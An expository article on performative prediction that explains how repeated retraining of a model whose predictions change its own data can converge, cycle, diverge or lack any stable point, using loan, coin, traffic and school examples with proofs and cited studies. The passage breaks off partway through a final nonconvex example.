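# Oscillation and nonexistence of stable points under repeated retraining

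## Models trained on data they have changed

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. A bank acts on the scores it gives loan applicants, and a navigation service uses its travel time forecasts to send drivers down one road rather than another. Both actions affect what happens next. When the institution later trains a new model on fresh data, the old model has helped to produce that data, and the new model then changes the data again. Repeated retraining may settle on a stable model, which stays the same when retrained on the data it helps produce. It may also alternate forever between two models or diverge, and some problems have no stable model. A similar difficulty arises in Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle about a man who has reason to avoid whichever city he expects to choose.

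In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the worry back to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it forecast and so invalidate itself. The mathematical treatment now in use comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Performative Prediction* founded the field and gave the survey its title.

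### A loan that grows riskier because of its price

Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default. The bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes the repayments harder to meet and the applicant more likely to default than the model estimated. Here the prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect, because drivers choose a road that is forecast to be clear and fill it.

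The interest rate can also change who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a simple lending market in which low-risk borrowers care more about the cost of a loan than high-risk borrowers do. Higher rates drive safer customers away, so the bank's next training set contains a larger share of risky ones, although a borrower with any given risk score is no more likely to default than before. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add that applicants may change their payment patterns or other financial features to get a better score. They suggest that a bank might account for the burden of high rates by making its predictions conditional on the rate it charges. Strategic behaviour is harder to correct for, because it breaks the correlations the model learned from past customers.

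*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment on how interest rates affect default. A Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to annual rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, against a base rate of 19%. Mexican central bank regulators had predicted a fall of 8.6 points on average. Among the newest borrowers, the rate had no effect on default. Over 18 months, losing a job raised default about seven times as much as the 30-point difference in rates did. Higher rates therefore do increase default, as in the textbook story of the self-fulfilling loan, but the effect is modest, at least for these borrowers. Because the experiment followed people who already held the card, it could not measure how rates change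 the pool of applicants.

The bank cannot easily tell whether a recession, a new competitor or the model itself changed the data. In each case, the model's errors grow because the new data no longer resemble the training data. Practitioners call this distribution shift, and they usually respond by retraining the model on the most recent data. Retraining appeals to the bank because the procedure is the same whatever the cause. But when the model is the cause, each retraining shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues describe the usual view of retraining as a cat and mouse game, and propose a more hopeful view, that retraining may bring the model and the population into balance.

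### Retraining, stable models and optimal models

A model's parameters $\theta$, a list of numbers, determine its predictions. A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ scores how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on a single case $z$, which usually consists of a person's features and the outcome; lower is better. Ordinary machine learning looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on one fixed distribution of cases. Performative prediction replaces this with a **distribution map**, a rule $D(\theta)$ that gives the distribution of data produced when the institution deploys the model $\theta$. Deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of when it is deployed or which models came before it. The basic theory leaves out anything else that might change the data, such as job losses.

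**Retraining** means replacing the deployed model by the one with the lowest expected loss on the data that the deployed model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta').$$

The subscript under the expectation contains the old model, which generates the data, while the minimisation is only over the new model. The procedure therefore treats the data as if they would stay the same after the new model replaces the old one.

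A **stable model** is one that retraining returns unchanged, because it already has the lowest expected loss on the data it produces:

$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(z;\theta').$$

An **optimal model** has the lowest loss once every candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_O \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

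In the last formula, $\theta$ appears in both the loss and the distribution, which is the only difference between optimality and stability. An institution can test a model for stability by deploying it, collecting data, and looking for a model that does better on those data. Testing for optimality is much harder because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the institution generally cannot tell from one deployed model's data how another model would perform after its own deployment.

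Even the simpler test assumes that the institution sees all the data, but a lender learns about repayment only from applicants it accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how much damage the missing data can do, using an example in which the population does not react to the model. Every applicant would repay, and nine tenths of them have a feature that the model can penalize. A bank that starts with even a slight penalty on this feature rejects all of those applicants, sees only repaid loans from the rest, and retrains to the heaviest penalty its model class allows. With complete data, retraining would have removed the penalty in one step. The basic theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the institution sees the full distribution $D(\theta)$.

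### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin, small enough to work through by hand. Each toss comes with a feature $x$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A model with the single parameter $\theta$ predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$. The true probability depends on the feature and also on the prediction:

$$P(\text{heads} \mid x) = \tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x.$$

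The number $\mu$ measures how informative the feature is by itself, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the coin follows the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

For squared loss on fixed data, the best prediction is the true probability. Retraining therefore sets the new parameter to the coin's bias under the old one, which gives $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$. If $\mu = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the starting model is $\theta = 0$, which always predicts one half, the next three values are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248. Each round closes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model, which solves $\theta = \mu + \varepsilon\theta$ and is therefore $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$.

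The optimal model minimizes expected loss on its own data, which change with $\theta$. That loss is $\tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is smallest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.333$.

| Model | Predicted chance of heads, $x=+1$ | True chance after deployment | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.2500 |
| First retraining, 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
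| Second retraining, 0.24 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| Third retraining, 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 | 0.1877 |
| Stable, 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecast matches the coin's true probability. The optimal model forecasts 83% when the true probability is 77%, but it has a lower loss because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering loss this way "steering", and distinguish it from "learning", which means fitting the data as they are.

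Retraining cannot find the gain from steering, because the optimal model looks worse than the stable model on the data that the stable model produces, where the optimal model's loss is 0.1944. Retraining would also replace the optimal model if someone deployed it. On the data the optimal model produces, the best fit is 0.267, with an apparent loss of 0.1789. Deploying this replacement moves the coin again and raises its loss to 0.1860, so the apparent improvement disappears and the institution is left with a worse model.

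### A stable model can be the worst one available

In the coin example, settling for stability increases squared loss by about 0.004, which few institutions would notice. Whether the increase stays small in general depends on the shape of the loss and on how strongly the data change in response to the model. Four technical terms describe these properties.

A loss is convex in the parameters if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which means that every local minimum is also a global minimum. It is strongly convex with constant $\gamma$ if it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, so it has only one minimum. It is smooth with constant $\beta$ if its gradient in the parameters changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data or in the parameters. The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ between two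 distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

The last of these gives a measure of how strongly a population reacts. The sensitivity of a distribution map is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of models, that is, the most the data can move per unit change in the parameters. The $\varepsilon$ of the coin is its sensitivity in just this sense. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. At first sight this is reassuring: if the population reacts weakly, a stable model should be nearly optimal.

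Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that the reassurance can be empty. In their construction, deploying $\theta$ produces a single data value, $z = \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2.$$

The first term rewards a model for pointing in the same direction as the data, and the second penalises large parameters. Substituting $z = \varepsilon\theta$ gives each model's loss on its own data, $(\tfrac{\gamma}{2} - \varepsilon\beta)\theta^2$. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\gamma/(2\beta)$, this loss is negative for every model except $\theta = 0$, where it is zero. The model $\theta = 0$ therefore has the highest loss on its own data of any model in the class, yet it is the only stable model except in the borderline case $\varepsilon = \gamma/\beta$.

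For example, let $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, and let $\theta$ range from $-1$ to $1$. An institution that starts at $\theta = 1$ has a loss of $-0.25$, the lowest possible. (Only differences in loss matter here; adding a constant would make all the values positive.) Its data are at 0.75, and for data fixed there the best parameter is 0.75, with an apparent loss of $-0.28$. When the institution deploys this model, the data move to 0.5625 and the actual loss is $-0.14$. After the next round, the actual loss is $-0.08$. With repeated retraining, $\theta$ converges smoothly to zero. Each step reduces the loss on the current data, but the actual loss rises towards its maximum.

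The loss is smooth and strongly convex, and the sensitivity is low enough to satisfy $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$, the condition under which Perdomo and colleagues guarantee that retraining converges. Their distance bound also holds, but it only puts the stable and optimal models within 1.5 of each other, in a class where every model is within 1 of zero. Miller and colleagues can make the gap in loss between the two models as large as they like by widening the range of $\theta$.

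This constructed case shows that a model can stop changing under retraining and still be a bad model. It does not show that lenders or navigation services actually retrain their way to the worst one. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed and learn nothing about how those ideas would fare outside. To find the optimal model, an institution has to anticipate how the population will react to models it has not yet deployed, which requires knowledge of the distribution map that most institutions lack. Reaching a stable model requires less of this knowledge, and it is still useful because the institution no longer has to keep retraining to catch up with changes its own model causes.

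### Existence, convergence and computation

For the coin, a stable model exists, retraining reaches it, and a line of algebra is enough to find it. In harder problems, some of these can be true without the others.

Whether a stable model exists depends on the loss and the distribution map, not on the procedure the institution follows. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists when the parameters range over a closed and bounded convex set, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite. If a population reacts abruptly because the institution treats people differently on either side of a cut-off, the sensitivity is not finite, and there may be no stable model.

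Repeated retraining can fail to converge even when a stable model exists. It can oscillate forever around the stable model without reaching it, and an institution that observes only its own sequence of models could not tell this case from one where no stable model exists.

When retraining fails to find a stable model, a cleverer procedure might still succeed, but the known results are mostly discouraging. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once the population reacts even slightly more strongly than the convergence guarantee allows, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method for that problem exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The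 Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this obstacle by letting the institution draw its model at random from several and requiring only that the mixture as a whole be stable.

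## How sensitivity decides whether retraining settles, cycles or runs away

Retraining converges when the data react weakly enough to the model, and how weakly they must react depends on the loss. The condition that Perdomo and colleagues proved combines the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, the smoothness $\beta$ and the strong convexity $\gamma$ into a single number, the feedback ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}.$$

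If $\rho$ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists and retraining approaches it from any starting point. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, this is no longer guaranteed. Retraining still converges in some of these problems, but in others the model's parameters alternate or grow without limit.

### Why a feedback ratio below 1 is enough

The proof compares two banks that differ only in their current model, $\theta$ for one and $\varphi$ for the other. Each then retrains on its own data, producing $G(\theta)$ and $G(\varphi)$ respectively. The aim is to show that the new models are closer together than the old ones.

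Sensitivity limits the difference between the two banks' data to $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\varphi\rVert$. The second bank's new model, $G(\varphi)$, minimizes the average loss on that bank's data, so its average gradient there is zero. The gradient at the same model is usually not zero on the first bank's data, but it changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit that the data move, so its length is at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\varphi\rVert$.

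Strong convexity turns this small gradient into a small distance. On the first bank's data the minimum is at $G(\theta)$, and the gradient grows by at least $\gamma$ for every unit of distance from there. Dividing the largest possible gradient by $\gamma$ therefore gives the largest possible distance between the two new models:

$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\varphi)\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\varphi\rVert \;=\; \rho\,\lVert\theta-\varphi\rVert.$$

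(If a minimum lies at the edge of the permitted range, its gradient need not be zero, but a version of the argument with inequalities leads to the same bound.)

Banach's fixed-point theorem does the rest. Under this theorem, a map that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map again and again leads there from anywhere. Each retraining step is at most $\rho$ times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the sequence has to settle. It cannot have two places to settle, because retraining would have to leave both where they are and also bring them closer together. A fixed point of retraining is a stable model, and after $t$ rounds

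$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_S\rVert \le \rho^t\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_S\rVert.$$

Convergence can still be slow. To be sure of removing 99% of the initial distance, a bank needs seven rounds if $\rho = 0.5$, 44 rounds if $\rho = 0.9$ and 459 rounds if $\rho = 0.99$. At one round a month, 459 rounds take 38 years, and the assumption that only the model changes the data would fail long before then.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a weaker result for a bank that retrains on a sample instead of the full distribution. If $\rho$ is below one half and the samples are large enough, retraining very probably reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there. The sample size their proof requires grows like $(\varepsilon\delta)^{-m}$, where $\delta$ is the radius of the neighbourhood and $m$ is the number of variables in each record. With eleven variables and $\varepsilon\delta = 0.01$, that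 is $10^{22}$ records, up to a constant factor. No bank could collect that many, but much smaller samples may well be enough in practice.

### The size of the reaction and its direction

A model with one parameter shows what happens on both sides of the threshold. Suppose that the model predicts the same number $\theta$ for everyone, that the loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, and that after deployment every outcome $y$ equals $a + b\theta$. The best prediction for data at a single value is that value, so retraining gives

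$$\theta_{t+1} = a + b\,\theta_t.$$

The biased coin followed the same rule, with $a = \mu$ and $b = \varepsilon$. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by $|b|$ units, so the sensitivity is $|b|$. For this loss $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, which makes the feedback ratio $|b|$ as well. Unless $b = 1$, the only stable model is $\theta_S = a/(1-b)$, and every round multiplies the distance from it by $b$:

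$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_S = b\,(\theta_t-\theta_S).$$

With $a = 1$ and a starting model of 0, five values of $b$ give these sequences:

| $b$ | Stable model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.938 | Converges from one side |
| −0.5 | 0.667 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.688 | Converges, alternating |
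| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Two-cycle |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.625 | 3.438 | Alternates with growing swings |
| 1.5 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.125 | 13.188 | Runs away in one direction |

The size of $b$ determines whether retraining converges, and its sign determines the shape of the path. A positive $b$ describes an outcome that moves in the same direction as its forecast, like default on a loan whose interest rate depends on the predicted risk. Each correction then leads to another in the same direction. The corrections shrink toward zero if $b$ is 0.5, but each is 50% larger than the last if $b$ is 1.5.

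A negative $b$ means that the outcome moves against its forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that steers drivers leaving a concert away from a partly blocked main road and onto a small cross-country road, which then becomes congested. If the system retrained on that evening's data, it might send the next crowd back to the main road. Whether these swings die out depends on how many drivers follow the forecast. With $b = -0.5$ each overshoot is half the size of the last, with $b = -1$ the overshoots stay the same size, and with $b = -1.5$ they grow.

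Sensitivity is a distance and has no sign, so the feedback ratio $\rho$ is the same for $b = 1.5$ and $b = -1.5$. An institution that knows only $\rho$ cannot tell whether retraining will run away or alternate.

In both of these cases a stable model exists, but any distance from it grows by half every round. For $b = -1.5$, an institution that starts at 0.41, only 0.01 from the stable model, is about 1.3 away after twelve rounds. For $b = -1$, the two-cycle depends on the starting value. A sequence that starts at 0.3, for example, alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. For $b = 1$, no stable model exists, and the parameter rises by 1 every round.

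The training data don't show whether retraining will settle, cycle or run away. In every row of the table, each new model fits its training data with zero loss. In the two-cycle, the institution trains on data at 1, gets the model 1, deploys it, and then finds the data at 0. Testing the model before deployment on extra records from the same period would not have revealed the problem, because those records would also have been at 1.

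Limits on the parameter change the form that failure takes. Suppose $\theta$ must stay between −2 and 2. With $b = -1.5$, the swings grow until they reach these limits, and then $\theta$ alternates between them permanently in a two-cycle. With $b = 1.5$, the sequence stops at 2. The data are then at 4, and 2 is the closest prediction the institution may make, so retraining gives 2 every time. The model is stable by definition, although each of its predictions is wrong by 2. An institution therefore cannot conclude that the feedback was weak just because its parameters have stopped changing.

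### What fails without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if the loss is not strongly convex, if it is not smooth, or if $\rho$ reaches 1, even when the other conditions hold.

Without strong convexity, even the faintest reaction can prevent convergence. Let $\theta$ range from −1 to 1, let the data be at $y = \varepsilon\theta$, and let the loss be $\beta y\theta$. This loss is smooth and convex, but its graph is a straight line and has no curvature. After the institution deploys $\theta$, a candidate $\theta'$ has the loss

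$$\beta\varepsilon\,\theta\,\theta'.$$

The candidate with the lowest loss is −1 if $\theta$ is positive and 1 if $\theta$ is negative. Retraining from any starting model except 0 therefore jumps to one end of the range and then alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

This happens for every positive $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the data move only between −0.001 and 0.001, but the best model still jumps from one end of its range to the other because it depends only on the sign of $y$. The stable model, 0, is also optimal, since each model's loss on its own data is $\beta\varepsilon\theta^2$. Retraining therefore alternates between the two models with the highest loss on their own data.

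Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the shift after deployment can cancel the gain from retraining. In the linear example, switching the model from 1 to −1 lowers the loss from $\beta\varepsilon$ to $-\beta\varepsilon$, but deployment raises it back to $\beta\varepsilon$. The harm is small if the reaction to deployment is weak. With $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the alternating models have a loss only 0.001 higher than the stable one. The people the model scores might have more reason to complain than the institution, because a feature that counts in their favour in one round counts against them in the next.

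A penalty on large parameters can make the alternation die out. Adding $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss gives it curvature, and retraining then maps $\theta$ to $-\rho\theta$, as long as that lies within the permitted range. The parameter still changes sign each round, but the swings shrink if $\gamma$ is larger than $\varepsilon\beta$. If the reaction is weak, a very small penalty is enough.

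The example without smoothness, from the appendix of Perdomo and colleagues' paper, uses a loss with a kink:

$$\ell(y;\theta) = C\max(-1,\,y\theta) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}(\theta-1)^2, \qquad y = \varepsilon\theta.$$

The first term falls as $y\theta$ decreases to −1 and is flat below that. If $C$ is large, the best model is where the flat part begins, at $\theta = -1/y$. A small change in $y$ can move this point a long way, and the point changes sign when $y$ does. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $C = 40$, deploying 2 puts the data at 0.2 and makes −5 the best model. Deploying −5 then puts the data at −0.5 and makes 2 the best model again. Retraining alternates between 2 and −5 forever, even though 0.2 is a stable model.

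To illustrate a reaction that is too strong, the appendix uses squared loss with data at $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, which is the linear model with a positive $b$. The sequence runs away when $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more. The guarantee also ends at 1, so the theorem's threshold cannot be raised.

An institution can sometimes overcome a strong reaction by changing the retraining procedure. In the row of the table with $b = -1.5$, the first three models are 0, 1 and −0.5. If the institution knows that the reaction is linear, it can use these models to calculate that $a = 1$ and $b = -1.5$, then go directly to the stable model at 0.4. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) contains a similar result for a richer class of problems in which outcomes depend linearly on the deployed predictions. A suitable penalty makes retraining converge despite strong feedback, and the institution can calculate the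 strength of the feedback from two consecutive updates and use it to find the stable model of the original problem.

The second part matters because the penalty changes where retraining settles. In the linear model with $b = -1.5$, adding $\theta^2$ to the loss makes retraining converge to 0.286. The data are then at 0.571, twice what the model predicts. The institution still has to correct for the penalty, and the correction depends on the reaction being linear.

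Many models in use violate the theorem's assumptions. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee does not apply at any value of $\rho$. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) look for other conditions under which retraining such a network converges.

Abrupt responses to cut-offs, which Farina and Perdomo describe as common in practice, can also break the assumptions. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proves that when some people change their features to pass a cut-off and the rest do not react, retraining alternates between two cut-offs: the one that would be best if nobody reacted, and a higher one. As the share of people who do not react grows, the higher cut-off moves down towards the lower one and the swings shrink. If everybody reacts, there is a cut-off that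 produces data on which no nearby cut-off does better, but it disappears if even a small share of people do not react.

### A simulated credit market

The threshold of 1 cannot be raised for all problems at once, but it can be much too strict for a particular one. The constants $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ each describe a worst case, and these worst cases need not combine to create a feedback loop. Suppose a model predicts two outcomes with two parameters. The first outcome equals 1 plus twice the second parameter, and the second outcome is always 1. With squared loss, $\rho$ is 2, but retraining still settles. It sets the second parameter to 1 in the first round and the first parameter to 3 by the second round, and nothing changes after that because the first parameter affects neither outcome.

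Perdomo and colleagues saw a similar gap between the guarantee and the outcome when they simulated credit scoring. They took 18,357 records from *Give Me Some Credit*, a public dataset on Kaggle, choosing them so that about 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. Simulated applicants could manipulate three of the 10 features in each record: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they held. They could not change the others, such as age.

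The lender used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default, with a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex. Applicants wanted a low predicted risk but paid a cost for changing their features, proportional to the square of the change. Balancing the two, every applicant lowered each manipulable feature by $\varepsilon$ times its weight in the model:

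$$x'_S = x_S - \varepsilon\,\theta_S,$$

where $S$ marks the three manipulable features. A larger $\varepsilon$ means that manipulation is cheaper, and in this simulation $\varepsilon$ is also the sensitivity of the data. Whether an applicant defaulted did not change. The lender then retrained on the manipulated records, the applicants responded to the new weights, and so on.

The main runs used $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 1, 100 and 1000. Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and did not converge when it was too large. Only $\varepsilon = 0.01$ met the condition $\rho < 1$. The penalty gave $\gamma = 1000/18{,}357$, or about 0.054, and $\beta$ was at least 2, so the theorem could not guarantee convergence for any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.027.

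A second set of runs, with only two features, both open to manipulation, shows the gap more clearly. Retraining converged at $\varepsilon = 25$, roughly 900 times that ceiling, to a stable model close to the optimal one. At $\varepsilon = 100$ the models oscillated. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence in this problem, but far from necessary. Part of the gap probably arises because $\gamma$ includes only the curvature that the penalty adds. Logistic loss also has curvature, but it flattens out for very confident predictions, so a worst-case constant leaves that curvature out.

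Perdomo and colleagues also followed the loss within each round for $\varepsilon = 80$, recording the gain from retraining and the change after deployment separately. The lender's accuracy stayed near 70%, within a range of about one percentage point. Even at a sensitivity thousands of times above the guaranteed range, this kind of strategic behaviour did little damage to the lender's predictions, partly because all applicants in the simulation shift a given feature by the same amount. If only some applicants knew how to manipulate their records, or could afford to, the manipulation would also make safe and risky borrowers harder to tell apart.

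### Evidence from deployed systems

This experiment uses real loan records but simulates the applicants' reaction with a formula. Perdomo and colleagues did not observe a real lender, navigation service or fraud detection system cycling between models during retraining. The concert traffic that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe is also an illustration rather than a measurement.

Later work still uses the same kind of test. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) proposes a form of retraining that guards against errors in the data distribution, and tests it on the same Kaggle dataset, with simulated applicants and $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 100. In *Performative Prediction made practical*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) describe most work in the field as theoretical and dependent on strict assumptions that make it hard to apply.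 The evidence for retraining cycles in these works is mathematical or simulated, so it shows that cycles are possible but not how common they are.

The Mexican credit card experiment by Castellanos and colleagues allows a rough estimate of one part of the loop. Raising the annual interest rate by 30 percentage points increased default by 2.5 points, or about 0.08 points of default for each point of interest. If a bank added one point of interest for every point of predicted default, $b$ in the linear model would be about 0.08, and each retraining would remove more than 90% of the remaining error. To reach $b = 1$, the bank would have to add 12 points of interest for every point of predicted default. Through this channel alone, retraining should therefore settle quickly, and without alternating because $b$ is positive. The estimate leaves out applicants who manipulate their records and safer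 customers who go elsewhere.

A record of alternating models is not enough to show that a deployed system is in a two-cycle, because seasonal demand could produce the same pattern. A better test would be to redeploy an earlier model out of turn. The data that accompanied it before should return if the model causes the cycle, but not if the season does.

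## Problems where no stable model exists or none can be found efficiently

In most of the two-cycles described so far, retraining alternated between two models with a stable model between them. Some problems have no stable model for retraining to reach. This can happen when a tiny change in the model makes the data jump. If the data change continuously with the model, a stable model exists under fairly mild conditions, however strongly the data respond. But an institution whose model has many parameters may have no practical way to find it.

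### A forecast that is wrong on both sides of a cutoff

Suppose a school gives every student in a group the same forecast $\theta$, the probability of dropping out. If the forecast is at least one half, the school tutors the group and everyone graduates. If the forecast is lower, the school does nothing and everyone drops out. The loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, where

$$y = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (graduates)} & \text{if } \theta \ge \tfrac12,\\ 1 \text{ (drops out)} & \text{if } \theta < \tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

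Perdomo and colleagues use this rule, though not the school example, to show that a problem can lack a stable model. Since all students have the same outcome, the best forecast for the data is that outcome. If the forecast $\theta$ is below one half, everyone drops out and the best forecast is 1. If $\theta$ is one half or more, everyone graduates and the best forecast is 0. No forecast is therefore the best one for the data it produces. A school that starts at 0 retrains to 1, then back to 0, and alternates forever.

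The problem still has an optimal model. Below one half, a forecast's loss on its own data is $(1-\theta)^2$, which is always more than $\tfrac14$. From one half upwards the loss is $\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = \tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac14$. The optimal forecast is therefore one half, while the two forecasts that retraining alternates between have a loss of 1, the highest possible. (Farina and Perdomo count a forecast of exactly one half as low, which changes none of this.)

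Retraining would replace the optimal forecast immediately. When the school deploys a forecast of one half, everyone graduates, and a forecast of 0 fits those data perfectly. The school then deploys 0 and stops tutoring, and the next group drops out. The school's loss also differs from the students' interests. A forecast of 1 is wrong about every student, but it gets them all tutored, just as the optimal forecast does.

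The result depends on the jump being perfectly sharp. Suppose individual teachers decide whom to tutor, and their cutoffs are spread evenly between 0.495 and 0.505. As the forecast rises through that range, the share of students who drop out falls steadily from 1 to 0. At a forecast of one half, half the students drop out, so the best forecast for those data is again one half. This model is stable, and it is also optimal.

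Retraining is no more likely to find the stable forecast of one half, though. The dropout share changes 100 times as much as the forecast, so the feedback ratio $\rho$ is 100. If a school starts with a forecast of 0.501, retraining moves it to 0.4, then to 1, then to 0, and it then alternates between 1 and 0. Narrowing the spread of the teachers' cutoffs makes the feedback stronger, but one half remains stable until every teacher uses the same cutoff.

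### Why a continuous reaction leaves a stable model in place

The existence result of Perdomo and colleagues, described earlier, comes from a fixed-point argument. The argument is short when the model has a single parameter between 0 and 1 and any data has a single best model. Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that retraining produces after the institution deploys $\theta$. Because $G(\theta)$ also lies between 0 and 1, the difference $G(\theta)-\theta$ is zero or positive when $\theta = 0$ and zero or negative when $\theta = 1$. If the difference changes continuously with $\theta$, it must be zero somewhere, and a model where it is zero is stable.

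In the school with one shared cutoff, the difference is never zero. It falls from 1 towards $\tfrac12$ as the forecast rises towards the cutoff, then jumps to $-\tfrac12$ at the cutoff.

For several parameters, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this argument. It guarantees that every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves some point where it is. But a loss that is convex but not strongly convex may have several minima, so retraining can produce a set of equally good replacements. Perdomo and colleagues therefore use Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a set to each point. It yields a stable model, meaning one that belongs to its own set of best replacements.

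Kakutani's theorem has three conditions, and the assumptions about the problem supply them:

- Every deployed model has at least one best replacement. This follows because the parameter set is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous.
- The best replacements form a convex set. If two models tie for the lowest loss and the loss is convex, every model on the line between them ties as well.
- Best replacements survive limits. If a sequence of deployed models approaches $\theta$, and their best replacements approach $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is a best replacement for $\theta$. Finite sensitivity ensures this, because the expected loss of each candidate then changes continuously with the deployed model.

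With the loss $\beta y\theta$ from the previous section and data at $y = \varepsilon\theta$, a stable model exists because of a tie. The best replacement jumps from 1 to −1 as the deployed model passes 0, much as the school's forecast jumps at the cutoff. But when the deployed model is exactly 0, all models between −1 and 1 have the same loss, so 0 is a best replacement for itself and is therefore stable. The school has no such tie at one half, where everyone graduates and 0 is the only best forecast.

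If the loss is convex, the set of models is closed, bounded and convex, and the outcome responds to the model without jumps, then a stable model exists whatever the feedback ratio. Strong feedback can still stop retraining from reaching it. For example, if the outcome is $1-\sqrt{\theta}$ for $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the response becomes infinitely steep as $\theta$ approaches 0, but it is continuous, and $\theta \approx 0.382$ is stable.

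### Unbounded ranges and nonconvex losses

If the parameters are unbounded, there may be no model that matches the data it produces. The linear model with $b = 1$, for example, has no stable model unless $a = 0$. A small change in $b$ is enough to create one, since $\theta = 100a$ is stable if the data lie at $a + 0.99\,\theta$. Data at $1 + 2|\theta|$, by contrast, lie above $\theta$ for every possible model, and still do after small changes to the 1 and the 2. Bounding the range of $\theta$ would create a stable model at its upper limit, as it did for $b = 1.5$.

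A nonconvex loss can remove the stable model even when the range is bounded and the reaction is weak. Let $\theta$ lie between −1 and 1, let the data be at $y = \varepsilon\theta$ with $\varepsilon$ positive, and let the loss be $y\theta - \theta^2$. After the institution deploys $\theta$, a candidate $\theta'$ has the loss

$$\varepsilon\theta\theta' - \theta'^2.$$

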